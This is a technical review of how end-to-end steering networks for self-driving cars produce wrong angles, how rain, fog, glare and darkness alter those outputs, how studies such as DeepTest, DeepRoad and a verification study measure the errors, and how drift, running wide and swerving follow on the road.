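# Hazards on the road from wrong steering outputs of neural networks

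## What does a steering network output, and when is that output wrong?

An end-to-end driving model is one neural network that maps sensor data, usually camera images, directly to a driving command or a planned path. The older alternative is a chain of separate programs for finding lanes and vehicles, predicting what those vehicles will do, planning a path, and working the steering and pedals. Engineers design the connections between those programs by hand. An end-to-end model gets its connections from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs resemble what human drivers did in many hours of recorded driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to ALVINN, a small network that steered from road images in 1989.

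A steering network outputs a steering value for any image. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) gives the example of a model trained only on highways, which still produces steering angles on a narrow city street, in the same format and with no warning. The same happens with an image full of rain or low sun. If the value is wrong and nothing else in the car intervenes, the front wheels follow it.

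### From one image to the front wheels

DAVE-2, which the chip company NVIDIA built in 2016, is the easiest network to follow from end to end. It is now outdated, but much later work on steering errors uses it or a close relative. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes each step. A camera behind the windshield takes 30 pictures a second. The software splits each picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and a first, fixed layer rescales the values to a standard range. Five convolutional layers then slide small filters across the picture and record where each filter's pattern appears. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from all units of the previous layer, reduce the result to a single number. The network has about 250,000 weights.

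The network outputs 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the circle the car should drive. It uses 1/r instead of r because r is infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive). An output of 0.005 means a right turn with a radius of 200 m.

Geometry converts this into a road-wheel angle, the angle of the front wheels. At low speed, the tangent of that angle is roughly the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) times 1/r. For a wheelbase of 2.8 m and an arc of radius 200 m, the angle is 0.8°. The steering-wheel angle is the road-wheel angle multiplied by the steering ratio, which is between about 12 and 20 in most passenger cars. With a ratio of 16, the steering wheel turns by 13°.

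The car's electrical and mechanical systems carry out the steering command in the last step. UniBw's *Lateral Control*, a page from the German armed forces' university in Munich, describes one arrangement in which the software sends the desired angle to the power steering over the CAN bus, the car's internal data network, and the power steering sets the angle by itself. It also accepts a torque, or turning force, instead of an angle.

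To train DAVE-2, NVIDIA recorded about 72 hours of driving and paired each image with the steering command the driver was giving at that moment. Training minimised the mean squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. Human drivers rarely stray far from the lane centre, so a network trained on their data alone does not learn to return to it. NVIDIA therefore added images showing the car shifted or rotated in its lane, each paired with a steering value that would bring it back within two seconds.

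### Classes, angles and paths

The coarsest output a steering network can give is a class. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) sorted the steering angles in a public set of Udacity driving recordings into left, straight and right. They chose the cut-off, 0.15 in the dataset's own units, based on the spread of the data and talks with domain experts. This made 70% of the images "straight" and left 15% on each side. An image is "misclassified" if the network's class differs from the label. Their two networks classified 90% and 86% of images correctly. It is hard to tell how dangerous the errors were, because they all count equally. Outputting "right" when the true angle is just below the cut-off, which would hardly change the car's path, counts the same as confusing left with right.

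A steering network outputs a continuous angle, so its mistakes are steering errors rather than misclassifications. The steering error is the difference between the angle the model commands and the angle that would keep the car on its intended path. Nearly every frame has some error, so an output counts as wrong only when its error exceeds a tolerance that somebody has to choose. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, accepted an average error below 2.5° and a car that stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. They state that they based these limits on common sense and experience.

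The effect of an error in degrees depends on whether the angle is measured at the road wheels or the steering wheel. An error of 2.5° at the road wheels puts a car that should be going straight onto an arc with a radius of about 64 m, which is a sharp turn. The same error at the steering wheel, with a steering ratio of 16, gives a radius of about a kilometre. Ul Haq and colleagues found no documentation of the unit in the Udacity data and followed earlier researchers in taking one unit as 25°. The most extreme value that Chernikova and colleagues list, −2.05, would then be 51°, more than the front wheels of most cars can turn. So the angles are probably those of the steering wheel, in which case errors on this widely used dataset are smaller at the road wheels than they look.

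Most current research models output neither a class nor an angle. Guan and colleagues call the trajectory, a planned path over the next few seconds, the dominant interface in the field. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) notes that some benchmarks now accept only waypoints, the points that make up such a path, and offer no way to submit direct steering commands. A close cousin of the path is curvature, which is 1/r again. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, distinguishes direct control, meaning a steering, throttle and brake value for this instant, from a profile of speed and curvature over a stretch of future time. Two examples of the second approach:

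- *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a model from NVIDIA, produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature at ten per second, which together describe a path of about six seconds.
- Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a network from the company comma.ai that outputs a desired curvature and acceleration and runs in a driver-assistance product.

In both designs a separate piece of software, the controller, works out the steering needed to follow the plan.

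NVIDIA's group changed its network's output from a steering angle to a path, and *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the reasons. Where a real car goes depends on the steering angle, but also on the car's dynamics and geometry, the road surface and the road's sideways slope, and ignoring these can keep the car from staying centred in its lane. A steering angle also doesn't show where the car is heading next, and it is hard to combine with an obstacle detector. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) reports another advantage of a path. A controller that follows one keeps measuring how far the car is from it and corrects the error, whereas a sequence of raw commands has no such feedback and drove poorly in that paper's tests.

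When a network outputs a path, its error is usually measured as the distance in metres between the planned points and a reference path. The wheel angle can then be wrong because the plan is bad or because the controller follows a good plan badly, and these causes are hard to distinguish. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced the controller in one simulator with another type, and their model completed half as many turns with the same weights.

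### Why there is often no single right angle

All of these scores compare the output with a reference, most often what a human driver did. Guan and colleagues object that a recorded path "is not a universal optimum", because it is one driver's choice on one occasion and may no longer be possible or even desirable once the car is slightly elsewhere. NVIDIA changed which path it treated as correct within one project. It first used the path its drivers took, which wandered around the lane centre with a standard deviation of typically 20 cm. Training on that target with shifted images led to poor driving on the road, so the group switched to the centre line between lane edges marked by human labellers.

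The correct steering angle depends on the car's position, as the shifted DAVE-2 images illustrate. On a straight road, a car half a metre left of centre should steer slightly right, but a car at the centre should not. The correct angle also depends on speed. Stocco and Calzana give a hypothetical example of a network that takes a 90-degree bend at some angle at 60 mph and at half that angle at 30 mph. Other manoeuvres need a larger angle at lower speed. For example, a car that has to get back to the lane centre within two seconds needs roughly four times the road-wheel angle at half the speed, because sideways acceleration equals speed squared times curvature.

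Stocco and Calzana, whose SelfOracle monitor tries to predict misbehaviour from camera images, distinguish it from a wrong output. They define misbehaviour as the whole system breaking one of its requirements because of the network's output, and they concentrate on collisions and on leaving the road. An output can be wrong without causing misbehaviour if the error is brief or later outputs correct it. Misbehaviour can also occur when no output counts as wrong. In a simulated drive by Ul Haq and colleagues, the error on every image stayed under 1°, well inside their tolerance, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre.

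### Four shapes of error

How an error runs over time matters at least as much as its size. Four shapes cover most of what goes wrong.

A spike is a large error that lasts one frame or a few. At 30 images a second, a frame lasts 33 milliseconds, and the steering motor and the car's inertia absorb much of the error. A spike can still affect the car afterwards, mainly by changing its heading. Gao and colleagues forced a wrong plan on their models for half a second inside a junction. This moved the car at most 0.1 m off its line but left it pointing 3–6° the wrong way, and some of the turns then failed.

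A sustained bias, even a small one, keeps the same sign long enough to move the car sideways. The drive with errors under 1° was probably of this kind, since errors that alternated evenly between left and right would largely have cancelled out. Bojarski and colleagues describe an early, clear case in their 2020 paper: DAVE, the 50-cm robot car that preceded DAVE-2, systematically drove towards the sun whenever it was low on the horizon. How soon a bias takes a car out of its lane depends on speed and on the lane budget, which is the room a centred car has on each side, or half the difference between lane width and vehicle width.

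In an oscillation, the steering command swings back and forth across the correct value. This can happen when the network corrects too strongly, overshoots, and corrects again. The average error can be close to zero, so the oscillation is easy to miss in summary statistics. Stocco and Calzana list its symptoms, abrupt changes of steering angle and unstable movement around the centre line, as failures of ride comfort. That seems right for mild cases, but in a narrow lane the same swing uses up room the car may need.

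A steering command can have the correct angle but come too late. Some of the delay comes from computation. *Alpamayo-R1* takes 99 milliseconds from input to output, and a car at 108 km/h travels 3 m in that time. Some of the delay is mechanical, and Goff and colleagues train their network in a simulated car with delayed steering response so that the network learns to drive with it. A network may also recognise a bend late because the image is poor. At the start of a bend, a late command leaves the steering angle too small until the delay ends. Delay is also a common cause of oscillation.

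### Recorded images and moving cars

Offline evaluation runs the model on recorded data and compares its outputs with the reference. The outputs do not control the car, so the next image comes from the human driver's recording however wrong the command was. In closed-loop evaluation the model drives, in a simulator or on a road, and each output changes the next image. Offline tests are fast and cheap, and they can detect a spike, but they cannot show how a bias moves the car towards the edge of the lane.

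The DAVE-2 simulator was an early closed-loop test built from recorded video of real driving. It warped each frame to show the view from wherever the network had steered the virtual car. When the car got more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a six-second human intervention and put the car back. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore gave a score of 90% autonomy.

When a model drives on its own outputs, it gets into situations that its training data lack. Goff and colleagues describe how small errors add up until the car is somewhere no human driver in the recordings had been, where the next errors tend to be larger. Gao and colleagues measured how often one model's planned point two seconds ahead fell outside a 1 m wide corridor around the human driver's path at junctions. This happened on 2–3% of frames when the model planned from the human driver's positions,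 and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving. They also compared four current models on turns. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans made from recorded positions, 86–95% of the plans succeeded. In closed-loop simulation, the same models completed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for success was more lenient.

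### Supervised and driverless cars

The consequences of a wrong output also depend on who is responsible for noticing it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to correct it. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no human fallback within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and light it is designed for). A Level 5 car has no such restriction. The comma.ai network runs in a supervised assistant, and NVIDIA presents *Alpamayo-R1* as a step towards Level 4.

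In a supervised car, or a test car with a safety driver, many wrong outputs end in takeovers, which developers count. DAVE-2 steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. By 2020, the best version of its successor, PilotNet, averaged about 500 km on highways between takeovers, up from about 10 km for early versions. These figures are for a network supervised by an alert human. Without that human, another part of the car would have to detect the error each time, or the wheels would follow the wrong command.

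## How do rain, fog, glare and darkness change the steering angle?

Weather and light affect a camera-based steering network only through the camera image, so anything that hides a lane edge or adds a line that looks like one can change the steering angle. The optics are well understood, but a particular network's reaction to the altered image is much harder to predict, and most of the research is about that reaction.

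### What happens to the picture

Fog droplets scatter light from the road away from the camera and scatter daylight into it, so the scene loses contrast and fades towards grey with distance. The standard formula, Koschmieder's law, gives a pixel's brightness as J·t + A·(1 − t), where J is the brightness without fog, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and t is the share of light that gets through, which falls exponentially with distance. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If it is 100 m, a white line on dark asphalt keeps 74% of its contrast at 10 m and 22% at 50 m. The image still shows the lane edges just ahead of the car but may lose the bend they lead into, and then the network steers late.

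Raindrops on the windshield distort or smear whatever is behind them, spray from other vehicles hides the road markings, and standing water reflects the sky and any lamps. The effect of a drop depends on what it covers. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested this by covering part of the image in real night recordings. When the patch hid a hazard in the car's path, one current driving model planned to travel 2.75 m further and its collision rate rose by 4.4 percentage points. These errors concern speed more than steering, but a drop that covers the only visible lane edge should affect steering in a similar way.

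Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLKA*, recorded the lane-keeping assistants of rental cars around Tampa, Florida. In good conditions, most cars stayed within 0.1 m of the lane centre. In a sudden downpour, one car's lane detection became very weak, the car drifted more than 1.0 m to the right, and the assistant switched off. These assistants typically detect lane lines and steer in separate steps, so the case shows how rain degrades the camera image, but not how an end-to-end model would respond.

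Low sun can make the road too bright or too dark. The 2023 review *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* distinguishes direct glare, where the sun shines into the camera, from indirect glare, where a wet or shiny road reflects it. Both can saturate the image. Once the white line and the asphalt beside it have both reached the maximum pixel value, no later processing can tell them apart. When a hill or a row of buildings blocks the low sun, the whole road is in shade.

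Sunlight and streetlights can also create false lane edges. Guardrails, fences and overhead wires cast long straight shadows, and the bright strips between the shadows of a railing can look like painted lines. On a wet road at night, white and yellow streetlights leave streaks in the usual colours of lane markings. For *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such scenes in a simulator and ran seven lane-detection networks on them. Accuracy, the share of lane points that a network places within 20 pixels of their true position, fell on average by 7.2 percentage points with shadows, about 7 with reflections and only 2.6 with cracks, repairs and other road damage. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call shadows the most disruptive factor, but reflections did slightly more harm on their stricter measure, which counts whole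 lanes found or missed. Severity mattered more than type, with accuracy falling by 2.5 points in the mildest versions and 19 in the harshest.

At night, headlights illuminate a patch of road near the car. Beyond it, the camera can't see the markings, kerbs and trees that show where the road goes. The camera amplifies the little light it gets, which adds noise. Markings are more visible when their paint reflects more of the headlights' light back to the car. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) cites track and road studies in which this property, called retroreflectivity, affected lane detection, along with contrast and rainfall.

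### Why a network trained on clear images reacts unpredictably

If a network is trained only on clear images, its training never corrects the steering angles it computes for foggy ones. The network computes the same angle every time for the same foggy image, but nobody has checked whether that angle is reasonable.

In many steering networks, a unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Adding grey to the picture or dimming it pushes some units to zero and switches others on in every layer. The final angle is a weighted sum of the remaining outputs, so it can move left, right or hardly at all, and it need not move further as the fog thickens. Because consecutive frames in fog look much alike, the resulting error will often keep its sign from one frame to the next, creating a sustained bias.

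### DeepTest: the angle should barely change

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) was the first widely known attempt to measure these errors. A tester needs to know the right angle to call an output wrong, but nobody has labelled angles for every kind of weather. Tian, Pei and colleagues therefore altered images whose angles were already known. Adding fog to a photograph does not move the road, so the angle should stay nearly the same. Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

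DeepTest altered images in nine ways. It changed brightness by adding a constant to every pixel and contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. It shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred images, and it added fog and rain with Adobe Photoshop filters. A search then combined these alterations and kept the combinations that activated units in the network that earlier test images had not activated.

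Tian and colleagues counted an output as erroneous only if its squared difference from the human driver's angle exceeded λ times the model's mean squared error on unaltered images. Requiring an exact match would have flagged nearly every output. They mostly used λ = 5. For a model they call Chauffeur, with a mean squared error of 0.06, this allows a difference of up to 0.55 units, or about 14° if one unit is 25°, as the paper assumes. That is very loose for a road-wheel angle. The rule also gives less accurate models a wider tolerance, so the error counts for different models are not strictly comparable.

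The three models had placed second, third and sixth in a public steering contest run by Udacity, an online school. DeepTest found 6,339 errors at λ = 5, and the models failed in quite different ways:

| Model | Errors in added fog | Errors in added rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 4,112 | 27 |
| Chauffeur | 201 | 650 |
| Epoch | 135 | 64 |

Rambo was the most accurate of the three networks on unaltered images. Fog was much worse for it than rain, while Chauffeur showed the opposite pattern. Rambo's accuracy on unaltered images did not indicate either result.

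Raising the tolerance λ from 1 to 10 cut the rain errors from 6,133 to 63 but the fog errors only from 9,018 to 2,801. Most of the rain errors were therefore modest, but many of the fog errors were large, and Rambo probably made most of those. Tian and colleagues also checked the reported errors by eye, which they describe as subjective, and judged 130 to be false alarms because the steering angle looked safe.

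Retraining Epoch on its original data plus two thirds of the foggy and rainy images reduced its mean squared error on the remaining third from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But the training and test images came from the same drive and were made with the same filters, so the improvement shows that a network can learn to cope with a particular Photoshop effect, but not that it can learn to cope with real fog.

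### DeepRoad: was it the network or the picture?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's weather images looked unrealistic. The fog filter dimmed the whole picture and mixed in a smoke pattern, although real fog thickens with distance. The rain filter drew lines across the image without reproducing the way real rain wets the windshield and blurs the view. When a network fails on such a picture, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault.

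Their alternative was a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They trained it on Udacity's sunny frames and on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to convert the sunny frames to both conditions. They counted a steering output as inconsistent if it differed from the same model's output on the original frame by more than a set number of degrees. With a limit of 10°, Chauffeur was inconsistent on 4,839 snowy frames and 710 rainy ones, and a model called Rwightman was inconsistent on 334 and 656.

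The third model, Autumn, had 5,279 inconsistent rainy frames at 10° and exactly the same number at 20°, 30° and 40°, so every steering angle that changed by more than 10° changed by more than 40°. A network that was only somewhat confused by rain would have fewer large errors than small ones. *DeepRoad* suggests that Autumn suffers because it does not use information from earlier frames. But Autumn works on the apparent motion between frames, and it seems at least as likely that converting frames one at a time introduces flicker that the model treats as motion. If so, the objection to DeepTest applies to *DeepRoad* as well.

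*DeepRoad* acknowledges that it has no good standard for realism and that its generator may drop a tree or a car from the scene. It also provides evidence from real images that bad weather falls outside the models' training data. It used a general-purpose vision network to extract features from each image, then used those features to measure the image's distance from the training images. Most sunny test images fell among the training images, while rainy and snowy ones formed separate clusters. A single distance cut-off flagged all the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones.

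### Two simulated roads in four conditions

*DeepTest* and *DeepRoad* both evaluated networks offline, so neither shows whether a car would have left its lane. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) let the networks drive a simulated Tesla Model 3, held at 20 mph, in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The network received images from one front camera and controlled only the steering.

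One road was a highway loop, which the car drove in both directions. The other was a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial, where the tightest corners had radii of 22–27 m, compared with 45–63 m on the highway. For each road the group trained one network on clear images only and another on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. All four networks were small because the mathematical analysis takes more computation as networks grow. Each learned from a larger PilotNet-type network and then drove the route itself. Whenever it drifted off course, a conventional path-following program supplied the correct steering for the next round of training.

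"Low sun" here means shadow rather than glare, because terrain shaded the whole arterial at that sun angle. There was no artificial light, whereas at night the simulator switched on the headlights. Low sun therefore changed the arterial's pixels more than night did.

The lane was 3.5 m wide and the car 2.16 m including mirrors, which leaves a lane budget of 0.67 m on each side. Each network drove three laps in each condition, and leaving the lane at any point counted as a failure. The table gives the largest cross-track error (the distance between the car's centre and the lane centre). The words in brackets show whether a separately calculated limit on the steering bias stayed within tolerance.

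| Road and training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.28 m | 0.40 m (within) | left lane (outside) | left lane (outside) |
| Highway, mixed | 0.12 m | 0.11 m (within) | 0.26 m (within) | 0.16 m (within) |
| Arterial, clear only | 0.42 m | left lane (outside) | left lane (outside) | left lane (outside) |
| Arterial, mixed | 0.40 m | 0.59 m (outside) | 0.30 m (outside) | 0.67 m (within) |

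Networks trained only on clear images failed in five of the six degraded cases. Networks with mixed training passed all six, though on the arterial in low sun the car used its entire lane budget. The success on the arterial also looks fragile, because the group trained sixteen more mixed networks for this road and none passed a stricter limit. Every one that reached the fog test failed it.

### Bounding the drift at every strength

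Driving a lap tests the network at only one fog density. Ghalan and colleagues wanted a guarantee for all densities, so they used formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a set without running the network on each one.

They began with two images from exactly the same spot, one clear and one foggy, and defined everything between them by a single number s:

x(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

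The fog's strength, s, runs from 0 for the clear image to 1 for full fog. Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer and calculates a range that contains each unit's output for every s in a given interval. Where a unit switches on or off, the method encloses its response between two straight lines. The final range of steering angles may therefore be wider than the true range, but never narrower. Shorter intervals give tighter ranges, so the group divided the span from 0 to 1 into 16 intervals for each pair of images.

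At each position along the route, they subtracted the network's angle on the clear image from its angle on the foggy one to get the change due to the fog. They then averaged this change over the lap (133 positions on the arterial) to obtain the sustained bias. An earlier version of the test used only the worst frame and rejected networks that drove well. The tolerance for the average was 0.84° at the road wheels, the largest error the car can hold for 1.85 seconds at this speed without leaving its lane.

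The calculation lets the strength of the condition differ from one position to the next. Ten strengths at each of 133 positions would make 10^133 possible laps, too many to drive, but computing one bound takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. The largest breach came at night, when the bias of the network trained on the arterial road in clear conditions reached 13 times the tolerance.

On the highway, the calculation agreed with the driving in all six degraded cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the group chose the 1.85 seconds by looking at which highway laps failed, though they report that the highway results stay the same over a fairly wide range of values. The arterial is a better test because they reused the figure there unchanged, and the calculation agreed with the driving in four of six cases. In the other two, fog and night with mixed training, the network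 drove cleanly but the bound exceeded the tolerance. No constant strength of fog or darkness pushed the bias that far. It reached about 1.2 times the tolerance only when the strength changed along the road, always in the most harmful direction. Real fog is patchy, but it is very unlikely to vary in exactly that way.

The calculation also approved the arterial's mixed network in low sun, although this was the passing case with the least room to spare. It rejected the same network at night, although the network then used less than half its lane budget. This can happen because the bound measures only how far a condition moves the steering from its clear-weather value, not how well the network steers in clear weather.

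### Realistic fog that was no use

The group first planned to calculate the fog from Koschmieder's law, which would have given them a physical quantity to vary. On the road area, the formula accounted for 85% of the variation in CARLA's own fog images, but the network reacted far more strongly to the calculated fog than to CARLA's. Formulas for night failed in the same way. A difference that hardly affects a similarity score can still fall on the pixels that a network's filters respond to.

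*FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with three fog densities, offers similar evidence for object detection. Two standard measures of image similarity did not predict how well detectors would perform in its fog. *DeepRoad*'s requirement that test images look realistic is therefore reasonable but insufficient. A test image must also produce the same steering as the real condition, which a person cannot judge by looking at it.

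This should make readers cautious about many current results. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a test of recent driving models, calculates its fog from a scattering formula and imitates tunnel entry and sun glare by multiplying the brightness of the whole image by 0.4 or 1.6. Real glare saturates one part of the image and may leave the rest readable. Ghalan and colleagues replaced calculated fog with CARLA's fog, but that is also computer graphics, and nobody has shown that their networks would steer the same way in real fog.

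They also considered real photographs. An existing dataset pairs bad-weather images with clear images of the same places, but the images in each pair come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and traffic differ as well as the weather. They left out rain because CARLA draws it partly at random from moment to moment, and this randomness does not fit a straight line between two images.

### Does a worse strength in the middle explain the failures?

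In the paper, the arterial network trained only on clear images had a larger calculated bias at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun than at full strength. At full strength, the bias was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun. It was 1.01 in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 in low sun at s = 0.60, both above the tolerance. Someone who checked only the full-strength images would have approved both cases.

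The steering error is plausibly not always worst at full strength. As s rises, units in the network switch on and off at different points, so the angle can move one way and then back. A half-hidden lane line may also mislead a network more than a fully hidden one does.

Ghalan and colleagues also write that the larger bias at intermediate strengths explains why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. But the laps took place at full strength, where the calculated bias was within the tolerance. The car never met fog at s = 0.41, so the network's response to such fog cannot have pushed it out of its lane. The calculation classified both conditions correctly, but apparently for the wrong reason.

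Several other explanations would fit:

- **The clear-weather error comes on top.** In clear conditions this network already strayed up to 0.42 m from the lane centre. By the paper's own formula, a bias of 0.69 of the tolerance moves the car a further 0.46 m in 1.85 seconds. Together that is 0.88 m, well over the budget of 0.67 m. For low sun the sum is almost exactly 0.67 m. The two errors would have to push the same way at the same place, but over a whole lap that could easily happen.
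- **The average can hide a bad stretch.** A strong bias to the left on one part of the lap and to the right on another cancel in the average, and either could take the car out of its lane.
- **Errors may last longer on this road.** The tolerance shrinks with the square of the time that an error persists. If errors on the arterial lasted 2.2 seconds instead of 1.85, the fog case would fail at full strength. Low sun would need 3.0 seconds.
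- **The car's own drift changes the picture.** The calculation uses images from fixed positions along the route. A car that has started to drift sees the foggy road from places the calculation does not cover, where the network may steer worse still.

The group plans to check this by driving at the intermediate strengths. One complication is that a blend of a clear and a foggy image is not the same as thinner fog. At s = 0.41, the blend keeps at least 59% of the clear image's contrast at any distance, whereas in real thin fog distant objects still fade to nothing. The two nearly agree close to the car, which may be enough for lane keeping. So far, the paper has shown that the calculated bias can peak between the tested conditions, but not that a car passes at full strength and crashes at an intermediate one.

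### Several changes at once

Difficult conditions rarely occur alone, and a winter evening can combine darkness, rain and an unfamiliar landscape. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (February 2026), Mallak and Maalouf varied five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They ran closed-loop tests in VISTA, a simulator that builds its views from recordings of real drives.

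Changing one factor from what a network had trained on reduced the share of successful drives by these average amounts, in percentage points:

| Change | Drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31 |
| Day to night | 31 |
| Summer to spring | 15 |
| Cars to animals | 10 |
| Summer to autumn | 10 |
| Dry to rain | 7 |

Rain appeared surprisingly harmless, but the study describes it as moderate, and each drive lasted less than seven seconds (200 steps at 30 per second). A small steering bias might not have had time to take the car out of its lane.

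The effects were not additive. Moving from rural to urban roads and from day to night together lowered performance by 29 points, slightly less than either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides. Going from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered performance by 81 points. Differences between the recordings may explain some of this, since a night drive and a day drive are unlikely to follow the same road in the same traffic. Still, the pattern makes it hard to infer the effect of combined conditions from tests of one condition at a time.

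A conventional convolutional network's success rate fell from 100% to 41% after one change and was 39% after three. A vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, declined more gradually, from 100% to 63% after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. The transformer did worse in unfamiliar conditions when given 16 consecutive frames instead of one, with an average success rate of 49% compared with 57%. This is some evidence against *DeepRoad*'s idea that a memory of earlier frames protects a model in bad weather.

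A transformer trained on five winter drives in snow succeeded in 98% of tests with one changed factor, compared with 65% for one trained on five dry summer drives. With two changed factors, they did about equally well. The largest gain came from image features that a general-purpose vision model had already learned from huge collections of pictures. Networks using these features succeeded in more than 80% of tests even with three changed factors. The best averaged 88.5% but took more than two seconds per image, which is far too slow to steer a car. A faster variant reached 84% at roughly 40 milliseconds per image.

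Combinations of these conditions also cause failures on real roads. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025), from the group behind *OpenLKA*, examines failures in an expanded set of recordings. Rain spray, snow cover, direct sun and pale pavement each disturbed lane detection on their own. When several strong factors coincided, cars often strayed by more than 0.8 m and the driver had to take over immediately.

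Current planning models remain sensitive to weather. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested several of them in severe artificial fog, snow and brightness changes, and snow impaired them most. The paper proposes continuing to adjust the model while it drives. In fog, this restored 58% of the accuracy lost in the planned path, but reversed only 23% of the increase in collisions. In snow, the figures were 26% and 20%.

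## What does the car do when the angle is wrong?

A wrong steering angle makes a car drift, run wide, cut a corner, swerve, weave or take the wrong road, depending on the pattern of the error and the road at that moment. In a 2018 hazard analysis of automated lane centering, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) distinguishes between leaving a lane because the system steers too little to follow the road and leaving it because the system steers too much. The latter includes a second departure after an overcorrection. The analysis covers only electronic faults, but a car responds to a wrong command in the same way whether a damaged chip or low sun caused it.

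The same manoeuvres appear in ordinary crash statistics. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) sorts US crashes into nine groups, including road departure, loss of control, lane change, opposite direction and pedestrian. Riexinger, in a Virginia Tech thesis, lists four crash types that are more likely to be fatal than others: drifting out of the lane, losing control, head-on collisions and collisions with pedestrians. A steering error can cause any of these. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, classifies such outcomes by severity.

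### Drifting over a line

A sustained bias in the steering angle carries the car towards one side of its lane, often so gently that nobody inside notices. Where traffic keeps to the right, a drift to the left on a two-lane road leads into oncoming traffic, and the speeds of the two cars add up in a collision. On a motorway, the same drift leads into a car alongside. The sideswipe can be mild, but it may push either car into a barrier.

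A car that drifts to the right goes onto the shoulder, where there may be a broken-down car or somebody walking. Fixed objects stand beyond it. A column from the newspaper publisher CNHI lists trees, ditches and embankments on country roads, and kerbs, utility poles and concrete barriers in towns. A drifting car has room to come back if the shoulder is wide and paved, but not if there is only a narrow verge with a ditch behind it. Higher speed increases the danger because the same wrong angle moves the car sideways sooner and the energy of an impact grows with the square of speed.

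### Running wide and cutting in

In a bend, too little steering makes the car move towards the outside. This can happen because of a bias or because the correct angle comes too late. NHTSA notes that how fast an understeered car leaves its lane depends heavily on the shape of the road. With its wheels straight, a car may stay in its lane for a long time on a straight road, but in a bend with a radius of 50 m it is a metre off its line after 10 m.

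*DrivingBench* (2026) recorded a real car steering too late. Vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that take in images and text, steered a Toyota Corolla round a course marked with cones. The driving software between the model and the car limited how fast and how far the motor could turn the steering wheel. This limit prevented sudden swerves, but it also delayed the steering. In one attempt, the steering had reached only about 1% two seconds after the command, so the car went nearly straight on and ran wide.

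Too much steering in a bend moves the car towards the inside. NHTSA points out that a lane-centering system may deliberately aim closer to the inside line, as human drivers tend to do. This leaves less room for an error in that direction.

Whether it is worse to run wide or to cut in depends on the direction of the bend. Where traffic keeps right, a car that runs wide in a right-hand bend enters the oncoming lane, while one that cuts in crosses the kerb, where there may be cyclists or pedestrians. In a left-hand bend, the verge is on the outside and oncoming traffic is on the inside. A constant error of 1° to the left therefore makes the car cut in on left-hand bends and run wide on right-hand ones, and both take it towards oncoming traffic. Bends also often block the view, which leaves the other driver little time to react.

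### Swerving and weaving

A car swerves only if the steering error is large and lasts longer than a frame or two. *DeepXplore* (2017) found an early example of a large error by searching for images on which several networks trained for the same task disagreed. A DAVE-2 network correctly steered left for one photograph, but for a slightly darker copy it steered right, towards a guardrail. The test used still images, so it is unclear whether the outputs for the next frames would have corrected the error in time.

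A swerve can take the car into a vehicle alongside, a barrier or a pavement before anyone nearby can react. On a slippery road it can also start a spin. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) lists sharp steering beyond the car's limits and ice or a film of water under the tyres among the causes of a rear-tyre skid. Electronic stability control works through the forces on individual wheels, and the paper argues that it cannot recover a car that is already rotating too far. A spinning car may hit a tree or an oncoming vehicle with its side, which protects the occupants less than the front does.

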